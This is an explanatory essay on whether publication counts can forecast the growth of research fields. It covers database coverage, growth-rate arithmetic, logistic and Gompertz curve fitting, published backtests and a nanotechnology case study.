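# How reliably do publication counts forecast the growth of research fields?

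## What is being counted, and what counts as a good forecast

To forecast the growth of a research field from publication counts, an analyst counts the papers published on it in each past year, finds a trend and extends it. The method belongs to bibliometrics, the statistical study of scientific literature. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price used an early version in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (Price, 1951). He found that the literature of physics doubled every ten or eleven years, and suggested that the same curve would show how many research physicists the world would need in twenty years, or how large a scientific library would have to be. Universities and funders still want such forecasts when they plan posts, courses and buildings. How far they can trust them depends on what was counted and what they compare the forecast with.

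### From a database to a yearly number

A publication count is the number of papers on a subject that a given database and search return for a given year. The commercial databases Scopus (owned by the publisher Elsevier) and Web of Science (owned by the company Clarivate) index journals and conference proceedings that have passed an editorial selection. PubMed covers biomedicine and the life sciences. arXiv is a server on which researchers post their own papers, often before peer review.

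Even official publication counts involve a good deal of selection. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) counts the world's science and engineering papers using Scopus. According to its *Technical Appendix* (2026), NCSES includes research articles and conference papers, leaves out editorials, letters and working papers, and then removes journals and proceedings with doubtful peer review. This last filter has removed between 5 and 9% of articles every year since 2014. From 2008 to 2023, it removed 21% of articles in materials science but less than 1% in astronomy. After these exclusions, NCSES's *Discovery* (2026) reports 2,193,498 papers for 2014 and 3,525,866 for 2024.

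The total depends on the database. NCSES cites a comparison that found 27 million documents in Scopus and 23 million in Web of Science, with 18 million in both, so the two share only a little over half of their combined documents. For the years 1980 to 2021, van Bellen, Alperin and Larivière (2024), in *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database*, retrieved about 43 million articles from Web of Science and about 80 million each from Dimensions and OpenAlex, two newer databases that include many small journals. Output also grew faster in the newer two. This matters more for forecasting than the difference in totals, because an undercount that changes over time distorts the trend.

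Publication counts also depend on the search definition, meaning the keywords, categories, citation clusters or classifier used to decide which papers belong to the field. The breadth of that definition can determine whether the field appears to be growing. Ofer, Kaufman and Linial (2023), in *What's next?*, tracked 125 mostly biomedical topics in PubMed and found that RNA as a whole held a stable place in the literature for decades. Within RNA research, CRISPR (a gene-editing method that uses a guide RNA) and long noncoding RNA each rose tenfold in ten years, while ribozymes peaked around 2000.

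Counting papers by year causes two problems. A paper appears some time after the research it reports, and Price described this delay as unknown and variable. The count for a past year also keeps changing. NCSES's total for 2022 was 3,225,981 when its statisticians drew the data in February 2025 and 3,238,106 when they drew them again that August. Much of this kind of change is backfill, the late addition of older papers to a database, so counts for the most recent years tend to be lower than they will eventually be.

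### Papers, researchers and knowledge

"The field is growing" can mean that it has more papers, more researchers or more knowledge. Analysts forecast the number of papers, but readers often take the result as a forecast of the other two as well. Price made both inferences himself in 1951. He assumed that the amount published each year is proportional to the number of people at work, so he treated the publication curve as an index of scientific manpower. He also thought the curve could be used to estimate the size of scientific knowledge at any future date.

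Publication counts track the number of researchers less closely. In *Growth of global science*, Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026) compared papers in Web of Science with the number of university researchers in 47 countries. From 2000 to 2021, papers roughly tripled while researchers roughly doubled, and papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3. Some of that rise may come from counting papers worldwide but researchers in only 47 countries, although those countries account for more than 90% of the papers. If the figures are taken at face value, someone who forecast the growth in papers perfectly in 2000 and assumed researchers would grow at the same rate would have overestimated the number of researchers in 2021 by about half. A fixed correction would not have solved the problem, because the ratio of papers to researchers climbed until about 2015 and then levelled off.

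For knowledge the gap is probably wider, though how to measure it is disputed. In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, Milojević (2015) measured the range of concepts in physics, astronomy and biomedicine by counting the distinct phrases in samples of 10,000 phrases from article titles. This count grew only a few times over while the number of papers rose a hundredfold to a thousandfold, but the sample size meant that it could not have risen a thousandfold. The timing is better evidence. The number of physics papers fell to a fifth of its previous level during the Second World War, but the breadth of topics did not shrink. Physics broadened fastest in the 1970s, when its number of papers did not grow.

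Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, computed an index of how much structure the citation network contains, using 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020. The index rose almost linearly, while the number of publications rose exponentially. They concede that the index is not yet widely accepted. Still, researchers using two methods with little in common have not found knowledge growing as fast as the number of papers, so it seems unwise to assume that it does.

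### Growth rates, and the growth of science as a whole

The compound growth rate is the constant yearly percentage that would take a count from its first value to its last. If a count goes from A to B in n years, the rate g is (B/A)^(1/n) − 1. The doubling time at that rate is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. A field that grows 16% a year doubles in about 4.7 years (0.693/0.148) and is 4.4 times as large after ten.

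NCSES's world totals grew by an average of 4.9% a year between 2014 and 2024, which implies a doubling time of 14.6 years. The formula uses only the first and last years, so the result depends on which years are chosen. The same series grew 3.6% a year from 2014 to 2018 and 5.7% a year from 2018 to 2024.

This growth of science as a whole is the base rate for judging the growth of any single field, and estimates of it have fallen since Price. His doubling time of ten or eleven years corresponds to growth of about 7% a year. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes a wider range from Price's 1963 book, with the number of journals doubling every 10 to 15 years. Tijssen and colleagues cite a rate of about 5% a year since the 1950s. An exponential curve fitted to the cumulative totals of four large databases gives 5.1% a year since 1952, a doubling time of 14 years. When the fit starts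 in the seventeenth century, it gives 4.1% and 17.3 years. These differences compound over time. Over sixty years, a literature that doubles every 11 years grows 44-fold, while one that doubles every 14 years grows about 20-fold.

Price also expected the expansion to end. At the old rate, he wrote, there would eventually be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". His forecast, the best-known long-range one in the subject, was right that the early rate could not last, but Tijssen and colleagues point out that growth has so far not reached the ceiling he expected.

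No single base rate works for every database, as the rates below show. The percentages for PubMed's records and for Scopus are calculated from totals in the sources.

| What the count covers | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physics Abstracts* (Price) | 1920–1937 | about 7% | 10–11 years |
| Biomedical records behind PubMed (Ofer and colleagues) | 1979–2021 | 2.5% | 28 years |
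| Web of Science (Tijssen and colleagues) | 2000–2021 | 5.5% | 13 years |
| Scopus, filtered (NCSES) | 2014–2024 | 4.9% | 14.6 years |

arXiv is the extreme case. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the server's intake as 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The doubling time thus fell from about seven and a half years to about two. Boboris, who writes for arXiv, reports a sharp rise in submissions per author and holds AI tools partly responsible, which is one more reason not to read papers as people. In October 2026 arXiv tightened its limit on how much each author may submit, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put that month's intake at about 42,000.

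If a topic made up 1% of arXiv's submissions in September 2024 and still made up 1% two years later, its publication count would have gone from about 206 to about 404. The topic would have grown only as fast as arXiv as a whole, even though a chart of its count would suggest a boom. For this reason analysts often use publication share, which is a subject's papers divided by all papers in the same database and year. Ofer and colleagues use it throughout, expressed per 100,000 papers, because PubMed's yearly total rose from 274,000 in 1979 to 774,000 in 2021, which would have raised almost any topic's count.

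The growth factor of a field's share is the growth factor of its paper count divided by that of the whole database. If a field grows 16% a year in a database that grows 4.9% a year, its share grows about 10.6% a year (1.16/1.049 ≈ 1.106) and doubles in nearly seven years. Both counts have to come from the same database, or the result mixes the field's growth with differences in coverage.

Share has its own weaknesses. The average share of Ofer and colleagues' 125 topics rose over time, which could not happen if the topics were a fair sample of a fixed whole. The researchers suspect that indexers now attach more keywords to each paper, and that they themselves chose topics that are active today and overlooked ones that had faded. Forecasting the number of papers also requires multiplying the forecast share by a forecast of the total, and on arXiv the total has lately been harder to predict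 than the share.

### Scoring a forecast

The cleanest test is to publish a forecast and wait. That takes years, so researchers mostly use backtests, in which they make a forecast with only the data available at an earlier date and compare it with what followed. Kang and colleagues did something close to this when they fitted their curves to the first 70% of each series and extended them over the remaining 30%. A strict backtest would also need the database as it stood at the earlier date, because a series cut off at 2015 but downloaded today includes older papers that were added to the database after 2015.

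The usual score is the percentage error, which is the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome. It is easy to understand, but it can make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose a field published 960 papers in one year and 1,000 in the next. An analyst forecasts 1,200 for the third year, and the outcome is 1,030. The forecast is off by 170 papers, or 16.5%, which sounds respectable.

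But someone who knew nothing about the field could have repeated last year's figure, 1,000, and been off by 2.9%. Assuming the same percentage growth as the year before would have given 1,042, which was off by 1.1%. These are naive forecasts, the simplest forecasts to compare against, and both were more accurate than the analyst's.

The comparison can also show that a forecast is better than it looks. If a field doubles in five years from 1,000 papers to 2,000 and the forecast was 1,400, the error is 30%. A naive forecast of no change would have missed by 50%. A percentage error therefore means little without the naive error, which depends on how fast the field was changing and how far ahead the forecast was made.

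Many forecasts come with a range, such as "between 1,100 and 1,300 papers, with 80% confidence". Whether a single outcome falls inside its range shows very little about the forecaster's accuracy, but over many forecasts, the 80% ranges should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. If they contain it much less often, the forecaster was overconfident. A very high rate doesn't show that the forecasts were good, because a wide enough range will contain any outcome.

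Ofer and colleagues' backtest of five-year forecasts shows how much the choice of score can matter. They used R², the proportion of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, where 1 is perfect. Their best model scored 0.991, and a naive forecast based only on each topic's share five years earlier scored 0.973. Both scores are so high because the topics differ enormously in size, so a forecast gets most of its score by predicting that large topics such as ultrasound will stay large and small ones such as cannabidiol will stay small. When theyQ instead scored the percentage change in each topic's share, the naive forecast fell to 0.004 and the best model to 0.447. The model correctly predicted whether a topic would rise or fall 88% of the time, against a baseline of 70%, which is high because most of the topics rose.

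The model roughly halved the average error in forecasting the level of a topic's share, from 114 papers per 100,000 to 59. It is harder to judge how much of that improvement would hold in real use. The best version used a language model trained on data up to 2018, later than many of the years being forecast, and the authors acknowledge that information about those years may have leaked into the forecasts. On topics it had not been trained on, the model's R² for the level of share fell to 0.748, below the 0.919 of a simple linear model.

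## Growth curves and their test on nineteen established technologies

Ofer and colleagues trained one model on many topics at once. Analysts interested in a single field usually take the simpler approach of using a growth curve, a formula with two or three adjustable numbers. They set those numbers so that the curve matches the field's past counts as closely as possible, then extend it into the future. Two growth curves can match the same few years almost equally well and still differ nearly fourfold ten years later, so a long-range forecast depends heavily on which curve the analyst picked.

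### Three formulas and the reasoning behind them

The exponential curve assumes that a field grows by the same percentage every year. If P₀ is the number of papers in the starting year and r is the growth parameter, the number t years later is P(t) = P₀·e^(rt). An r of 0.3 means growth of 35% a year (e^0.3 ≈ 1.35) and a doubling time of 2.3 years. No field can grow exponentially forever, for the same reason that Price expected the growth of science as a whole to end.

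The usual correction is an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens out at a ceiling. The argument for it comes from the study of populations and epidemics. A new field's papers attract researchers, who write papers that attract more researchers, so at first the field grows in proportion to its size. Growth slows as the field runs out of people who might join and good problems its methods can solve. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) reviews models that treat an idea as an infection passing from scientist to scientist. Some of these models include a separate group for scientists who have met the idea but do not yet work on it.

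The logistic curve combines recruitment and exhaustion in one equation. If K is the ceiling, the field grows at a rate of r·P·(1 − P/K). Here r·P is recruitment, and the term in brackets is the share of K still unfilled, which is close to 1 when the field is small and 0 when it is full. Solving the equation gives P(t) = K / (1 + ((K − P₀)/P₀)·e^(−rt)).

The Gompertz curve also has a ceiling, but it starts to level off earlier and does so more slowly. Its formula is G(t) = a·exp(−b·exp(−ct)), where exp(x) means e^x, a is the ceiling, b shifts the curve along the time axis and c sets how fast it grows.

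| Curve | Growth rate relative to current size | Point of steepest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | constant, r | none |
| Logistic | r·(1 − P/K), falling as the field fills up | 50% of the ceiling |
| Gompertz | b·c·exp(−ct), falling by the same fraction every year | 37% of the ceiling |

None of this shows that a research field has a ceiling. Modis is an enthusiast for logistic curves and by his own count had fitted them to two or three data series a day for 22 years, but *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) still sets conditions for their use. Something must be able to multiply and have a finite niche to fill, and its definition should preferably be stable. A research field meets the first condition. The second seems doubtful to the extent that research creates new problems as well as using up old ones, and the third fails whenever the meaning of a search term drifts.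 Modis would also accept an S-curve if the data already follow a large part of one, but by then much of the growth to be forecast is over.

### Yearly papers or cumulative papers

An analyst can fit an S-curve to the number of papers published each year or to the running total, and the choice changes the forecast. If the yearly count follows the curve, the field's annual output rises to a ceiling and stays there. If the running total follows it, annual output rises to a peak and then falls back towards zero, because the yearly count is the slope of the curve.

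If a field's cumulative paper count follows a logistic curve, annual output rises and falls symmetrically, peaking when half of the field's eventual papers have been published. If the count follows a Gompertz curve, output peaks at 37% of the eventual total and then falls more slowly than it rose.

Modis shows the same difference with Microsoft's revenue. An S-curve fitted to the quarterly figures levels off, while one fitted to the cumulative figures implies a life cycle with an end. His rule is to use cumulative data for something transient, such as a product or a fad, and yearly data for something that will last. An analyst applying this rule to a research field must already know whether the field will last, which is a large part of what the analyst is trying to forecast.

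In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted logistic curves to the cumulative number of AI-related papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023. They put the ceiling at about 389,000 papers and the year of fastest growth at around 2024, and expected the current wave of AI to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough. They also fitted separate curves to individual arXiv categories. The curve for Computation and Language, which covers research on language processing, was steepest in 2022. This implies that the yearly number of papers in that category would peak around then and drop by roughly a quarter by 2025.

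Conference papers suggest growth rather than decline. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the papers that five leading AI conferences accepted. ACL, the one devoted to language processing, accepted 1,651 in 2022 and 4,547 in 2025. ACL and arXiv are different sources, but it is hard to see how papers at one could have nearly tripled while papers at the other fell by a quarter. The forecast's exception for breakthroughs doesn't apply, because Jin and colleagues regarded large language models as part of the existing wave. Their curves fitted the data up to 2023 closely. The later fall they predicted in yearly papers came from fitting an S-curve to the cumulative total, which makes yearly papers decline eventually whatever the data.

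### Early counts barely constrain the ceiling

An analyst who has chosen the right kind of curve still faces a harder problem, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that two fields each publish 100 papers in year 0 and follow logistic curves with r = 0.3, but one has a ceiling of 2,000 papers a year and the other 20,000. The last column adds an exponential curve with the same starting count and r.

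| Year | Ceiling of 2,000 | Ceiling of 20,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 382 | 440 | 448 |
| 10 | 1,028 | 1,834 | 2,009 |
| 15 | about 1,650 | about 6,230 | about 9,000 |

The two fields' ceilings differ tenfold, but after five years their counts differ by only 15%. Ten years later the field with the high ceiling is almost four times the size of the other. A logistic curve is nearly exponential early on, when the ceiling slows growth only slightly. In year 5 the growth rate is 0.24 with the low ceiling, 0.29 with the high one and 0.30 with no ceiling at all, and the analyst has to infer the ceiling from differences of that size.

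The problem is worse in practice because the analyst doesn't know r or the exact starting level either. Suppose the true ceiling is 2,000. A curve with a ceiling of 20,000, a starting value of 102 and an r of 0.27 stays within 2% of the true counts in every year from 0 to 5, but in year 15 it gives about 4,550 papers instead of 1,650. Real counts vary by much more than 2%. Even if papers appeared independently of one another, a field that averages 300 a year would typically vary by about 17 (the square root of 300), or 6%. An analyst cannot tell the two ceilings apart from six years of such data. The yearly increases in the smaller field keep getting larger until about year 10, so for its first decade it looks like a field in early growth.

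Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data to study how much of the curve an analyst needs to see. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. But by the time a field has covered half of the range, its growth has already reached its steepest point. The simulated data also followed a logistic curve, so for a field that follows some other path, the error from choosing the wrong curve adds to this uncertainty.

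The errors also tend to go in one direction, with the ceiling estimated too low. In Modis's experience, every fitting program flattens the curve as early and as low as its settings allow. Marketing researchers found the same problem with the Bass model, an S-curve for the spread of new products. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, refitted it to twelve innovations as more data came in. Each time observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%. Even when they fitted the model to data simulated from the model itself, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low. When data are noisy and cover only part of the curve, the estimate tends to be close to the last total observed.

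Knowing about the bias does not fully prevent it. Modis corrected for it by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, but his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates still proved 18% too low ten years later, though, as he points out, this was within the error he should have expected. A more flexible formula doesn't seem to help either. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the model for six innovations, the estimates drifted more as data accumulated.

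*Forecasting with growth curves* reports a similar result from comparing seventeen curves on 25 series of telephone ownership in 15 countries. It fitted each curve to twenty years of data and forecast the next ten or eleven. The simple logistic and Gompertz curves did significantly better than more elaborate ones such as the extended logistic. Telephone ownership is well suited to an S-curve, however, because a population needs only a limited number of telephones. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for papers on a scientific topic.

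### What fits to real topics show

S-curves describe the past of many topics fairly well. Across 200 trending topics that an algorithm picked out of 5.4 million abstracts in computer science, particle physics, cancer research and mental health, the Gompertz curve fitted the yearly frequencies better than the logistic. Interest in a scientific trend thus tends to rise fast and fade slowly, with most of the papers coming after the peak. The typical trend lasted about a decade longer in the two medical fields than in computer science or particle physics. Some topics, such as neural networks, peaked twice, which a single S-curve cannot reproduce.

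Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, reached a similar result for whole fields. They fitted the yearly form of the Gompertz curve, which statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, to each field's share of arXiv papers up to 2018. The curve passed a statistical test of fit in 66 of 72 fields. They had selected these 72 from arXiv's 175 fields, keeping only those with at least ten years of papers, a single peak, and at least three years of data on either side of that peak. These criteria make sense for a study of life cycles, but they exclude fields that are still growing, which analysts most want to forecast.

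Fitting a curve to a finished history is also much easier than forecasting. In all of these comparisons, the researchers could see the peak before they fitted the curve. A good fit therefore shows that the curve's shape summarizes the history reasonably well, but not that anyone could have found the right curve from the first third of the data.

Some fields may not follow an S-curve. *Deeper into innovation forecasting* (2015) reports that most fields grow in dramatic bursts, by as much as a hundredfold in about a year. A logistic curve would need an r of about 4.6 to grow that fast, fifteen times the value in the example above. The paper suggests that the bursts come from a temporary feedback loop, for instance when scientists migrate from nearby fields into a promising new one, but yearly counts are too coarse to confirm this. A hundredfold rise is less startling if it goes from two papers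 to 200, but a forecaster couldn't estimate a growth parameter from the first two papers.

AI research offers a recent and less extreme case. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, which cover 80,814 conference papers from 2017 to 2025, the label "large language models" rose nearly ninetyfold at ACL, from 5 papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Some of this rise came from renaming, because the label absorbed an older one, "pre-trained language models", which had peaked in 2021. A broader count of all papers with a language-model keyword, across all five conferences, rose about elevenfold, from fewer than 340 a year before 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, which was still far faster than any growth in the earlier years of the series. Papers on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, rose from about 128 in 2022 to about 2,101 in 2025.

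Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, grew without any such break, from about 138 papers in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025, or 31% a year. All papers at the five conferences grew by 29.9% a year, so the field's share barely changed. An exponential curve would have forecast the growth of reinforcement learning well for those eight years but missed that of language models.

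Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether bursts can be predicted. They flagged topics that were new, had recently grown at least 2.5-fold in a year, had appeared at three or more of the conferences and were still of moderate size. They set the thresholds using data up to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics as of 2022. By 2025, 19 of the 71 flagged topics had at least tripled, as had 11 of the other 152. The burst rate among flagged topics was therefore 27%, twice the overall rate of 13.5%, and the flagged topics accounted for 63% of all bursts.

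That is useful for listing topics to watch, but two things weaken the result. The researchers chose their criteria after studying five known cases, including large language models, so the test wasn't fully blind. The conferences as a whole also grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic could triple its papers while its share of all papers rose by only about a third.

Growth rates can shift even when the count covers a whole discipline. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) estimates that a computer science archive's yearly growth rose from 9.5% in 2020–2022 to 25.2% in 2023–2025. Over nine years, the first rate would multiply the count by 2.3 and the second by 7.6. At the end of 2022, an analyst would have had no reason, from the counts alone, to prefer the higher rate.

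### Kamenetsky's backtest

*Predicting Trends in Peer-Reviewed Publications* (Kamenetsky, 2019) tested how accurate growth-curve forecasts would have been. Kamenetsky worked for the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research organisation of Australia's defence department, which wanted early notice of emerging technologies. He took yearly paper counts from Scopus for mature technologies, meaning those the general public had used widely for at least 20 years. They included penicillin, radar, the laser, Ethernet, HTML and USB.

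For each technology he fitted a Gompertz curve four times, using only the counts up to 1995, 2000, 2005 and 2010. He then compared each curve's forecast for 2016 with the actual count and labelled the forecast "close", "far under" or "far over". The totals below sum his results for the nineteen technologies.

| Forecast made in | Years ahead | Close | Far under | Far over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 21 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
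| 2000 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 2005 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 2010 | 6 | 13 | 2 | 4 |

The share of close forecasts rises from 26% when forecasting 21 years ahead to 68% when forecasting six years ahead. (Kamenetsky's text gives 28% and "more than 70%", which would be correct for eighteen technologies.) He concluded that accuracy was acceptable over five to ten years and declined beyond that. He then applied the same method to 22 newer technologies, including deep learning and CRISPR.

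Results also varied with the shape of the trend. Kamenetsky sorted the technologies by whether their yearly paper counts had risen and fallen once in a bell shape, were still accelerating (which he called exponential), or had several peaks.

| Shape of the trend | Technologies | Forecasts rated close |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | 10 | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Exponential | 5 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Several peaks | 4 | 5 of 16 (31%) |

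Penicillin accounts for four of the five close forecasts in the last group. For the other three technologies, HTML, Kevlar and the microprocessor, one of the twelve forecasts was close. This is consistent with the formula, which cannot represent a second wave of growth. But a forecaster could not have used the shapes to decide which forecasts to trust, because Kamenetsky assigned them after seeing the whole history, and in 2000 nobody knew whether a technology that had peaked once would peak again.

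The forecasts that missed were usually too low, with 26 far under and 13 far over. The imbalance comes entirely from the longer horizons. Of the forecasts made in 1995, twelve were far under and two far over, while of those made in 2010, two were far under and four far over. The low-ceiling bias described by Modis and by Van den Bulte and Lilien is a more direct explanation than Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Kamenetsky connects the misses with that law, but it is about people's expectations, and these forecasts came from a fitted formula. The general growth of science may also have contributed, since at 5% a year the whole literature nearly triples in 21 years, which would raise the counts for most topics.

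### How much weight the backtest can bear

Kamenetsky judged accuracy by eye, as he acknowledges, and proposed a numerical measure for future work. He set no threshold, so readers can't tell how wrong a "close" forecast could be. Judging from a chart probably overstates accuracy especially for bell-shaped trends. If a topic has fallen from 2,000 papers a year to 200, a forecast of 100 will look almost perfect on a scale that runs to 2,000, although it is off by half.

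He also made no naive forecast for comparison, such as repeating the latest count. If a topic grew steadily at 5% a year after 2010, repeating the 2010 count would have given a forecast 25% too low for 2016, which might well have been rated "close" on a chart. Valium and penicillin got that rating at all four dates. Their counts may have been easy to forecast by any method, in which case their ratings are little evidence for the Gompertz curve. The backtest shows that the method got better at short range, as almost any method would, but not whether the curve improved the forecasts.

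The growth curves' tendency to predict too low may partly reflect the choice of technologies. Kamenetsky included only technologies with twenty years of wide public use, so all of them had succeeded. A defence analyst in 1995 would also have been looking at ideas that later failed, and a growth curve might well have forecast too many papers for those. Raising every forecast to correct for the tendency would therefore be unwise.

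The four dates don't isolate the effect of the forecasting horizon either, because the later fits also had more data. The first USB standard came out in 1996, so a curve fitted to USB papers in 1995 had almost no data, whereas one for penicillin had half a century of papers. Some of the improvement between 1995 and 2010 must come from the technologies being older. The sample is also small, so 13 close forecasts out of 19 are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 46% to 85%.

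This was also not a strict backtest, because the publication counts behind the 1995 and 2000 forecasts came from Scopus, which Elsevier did not launch until 2004.

The Gompertz formula that Kamenetsky prints can rise towards a ceiling, but it cannot rise and then fall, whatever the values of a, b and c. Yet ten of his nineteen technologies have bell-shaped trends, and his fitted curve for CD-ROM papers rises and then falls. He most likely fitted the slope of the Gompertz curve to the yearly counts, which assumes that the cumulative total follows the printed formula. If so, all his forecasts assumed an eventual decline towards zero, including those for GPS, radar and the laser, whose paper counts were still accelerating in 2016. That would be another reason why his long-range forecasts were low. It would also mean that anyone who applied the formula as printed would get different results.

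In *Beyond S-curves*, a larger study, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) made the comparison that Kamenetsky left out. They took monthly paper counts for 148 arXiv categories, fitted an S-curve to the first third of each series and again to the first two thirds, and forecast the next three years each time. They did the same with ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts each value from recent values and recent errors. The median error was 36% for the S-curve and 38% for ARIMA, but the mean error was 985% for the S-curve and 50% for ARIMA.

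A few extremely inaccurate forecasts cause this gap between the median and the mean, and the researchers traced them to young categories that had barely grown yet. An S-curve must have a steep part, so when the counts were flat, the fitting procedure could place its start just after the last data point, which made the forecast badly wrong without worsening the fit. This error is the opposite of the low-ceiling bias, but both occur because early data barely constrain the later part of the curve.

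Glavackij and colleagues recommend ARIMA over the S-curve as the simple choice, though their detailed results are slightly better for S-curves than that suggests. In the smaller set of categories for which they break down the results, the S-curve had the lower median error in both young and established series. In established series its mean error was also lower, at 35% against 50%. The test did not include a forecast of no change, so possibly neither method would have beaten one. An analyst who fits an S-curve to a field with a long record can probably expect ordinary accuracy over three years. In a field with only a few years of papers, the same procedure will sometimes forecast a boom that nothing in the data suggests.

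## Nanotechnology: forecasts and outcomes

Kamenetsky tested a forecast on nineteen technologies that had all already succeeded. Nanotechnology is a fairer case because analysts were counting its papers and publishing predictions before anyone knew how large the field would become. The field deals with matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where many materials react, conduct or absorb light differently than in bulk. President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, in January 2000. The vision behind it also inspired programmes in other countries, according to *National Nanotechnology Initiative at 20 years* (Roco, 2023).

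### The counts since 2000

Mihail Roco, one of the initiative's chief advocates, worked on it at the US National Science Foundation. In *Nanotechnology Research Directions for Societal Needs in 2020*, Roco (2012) reported 18,085 papers worldwide in 2000 and 78,842 in 2010, a growth rate of 16% a year. He described the growth of the field's main indicators as close to exponential.

StatNano, which runs an online database of nanotechnology statistics, has a longer series. It counted 19,754 nanotechnology papers in Web of Science for 2000 and 141,663 for 2015. Its *Nanotechnology Publications* gives about 230,000 for 2022.

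StatNano's latest full-year world total is 260,026 papers for 2024, as of the end of March 2025. Two weeks earlier, its *Top 10 Countries by Nanotechnology Publications in 2024* (2025) reported just over 256,000 and warned that Web of Science would keep adding papers for months. StatNano's *Nanotechnology publications in 2025* had counted 163,391 papers by about July, a pace that would give between 270,000 and 280,000 for the year.

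### Extending the trend from 2015

A forecast for 2022 made in 2016 from StatNano's figures for 2000 and 2015 would have been 54% too high. Those figures give growth of 14.0% a year, and seven more years at that rate would have given about 355,000 papers.

The table extends the comparison to other years and adds two simpler forecasts. The counts for 2017, 2018 and 2020 come from StatNano (2018), a later StatNano report, and StatNano's *2020's Statistical Review on Nanotechnology Publications*. Each percentage is the gap between the forecast and the count.

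| Year | Papers counted | 14% growth continues | 5% growth, like science as a whole | No change from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 154,000 | +20% | +1% | −8% |
| 2018 | 166,000 | +26% | −1% | −15% |
| 2020 | 191,304 | +43% | −5% | −26% |
| 2022 | 230,000 | +54% | −13% | −38% |
| 2024 | 260,026 | +78% | −15% | −46% |

In each of these years, extending the trend gave a worse forecast than assuming the field would stop growing. The trend failed because growth slowed to about 7% a year after 2015. The analyst would have had fifteen years of data, so a lack of data can't explain the error. The best of the three forecasts used the growth rate of science as a whole instead of nanotechnology's own history. A straight line through the 2000 and 2015 counts would also have done fairly well, giving about 199,000 for 2022, which is 14% too few.

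A long-term average can hide a slowdown for years. Knowledgespeak, reporting on a white paper about Chinese nanoscience, put growth at 14% a year from 1997 to 2016, almost four times the rate for all research. But StatNano's count rose by only about 5% a year between 2015 and 2018.

The 54% figure is inexact because StatNano changed its search definition. According to its methods description, StatNano published its search in 2010 and revised it at the end of 2020. The current version includes MXenes and borophene, materials first made after 2010, so the revision probably raised recent counts more than early ones. StatNano's review of 2020 also gives the count for 2000 as around 22,000 instead of 19,754, though backfill may explain part of the difference.

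If the revision also raised the 2015 count by 11%, a forecast for 2022 on the revised basis would have been about 396,000, which is 72% too high. StatNano published the 2017 and 2018 counts before the revision, so the forecasts for those years can be compared with them directly. Those forecasts were already 20% and 26% too high after two and three years.

The later counts may not be consistent with one another either. StatNano's *Top 20 Countries in Publishing Nano Articles in 2021* gives nearly 202,000 papers for that year, which would mean output grew 14% in 2022, even though StatNano described growth as slowing at the time. Late additions to the database are a more likely explanation than a sudden boom.

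Nanotechnology seems to have stopped outgrowing the rest of science. StatNano put its share of all papers at 9.7% in 2018 and 8.9% in 2024. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because Web of Science had probably widened its coverage and the added journals may publish less nanotechnology. The two shares imply that the total number of papers grew by more than 9% a year, well above the 5.7% that NCSES found in Scopus for the same period.

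### A forecast of a shallow pause

By 2012 some analysts suspected that the boom was ending. Schmoch and Thielmann (2012), in *Cyclical long-term Development of Complex Technologies*, examined patents as well as papers, because Schmoch had found earlier that science-based technologies often grow in two waves. In that earlier study, 22 of the 44 complex technologies had followed this pattern.

In the first wave, patent applications rise while researchers explore what the science makes possible. Applications then fall because sales are too small to justify the spending on research. Some years later, a technical breakthrough makes practical products possible, and demand drives applications up again. The number of papers levels off shortly before the first peak in patent applications. For industrial robots, that peak came about 15 years after the first visible activity, and the second wave began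 about 10 years after the peak, once computers could control the machines.

Only half of the cases follow this pattern, so it is a weak basis for a forecast. An analyst who knew just that a technology was complex and based on science could have done no better than chance at predicting whether it would follow the pattern. The order of events is more useful, since a stall in papers would be a warning that patents are about to peak.

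Nanotechnology only partly fitted the pattern. Schmoch and Thielmann found that patent applications grew strongly until 2007, then more slowly, and fell slightly in 2009. The US count had been falling since 2006 and the Japanese count since 2007, while Germany's was flat and other countries' were still rising. The number of papers kept growing, but its growth slowed from a peak of 22% between 2001 and 2002 to 9% a year since 2008, a rate that still doubles the count in eight years.

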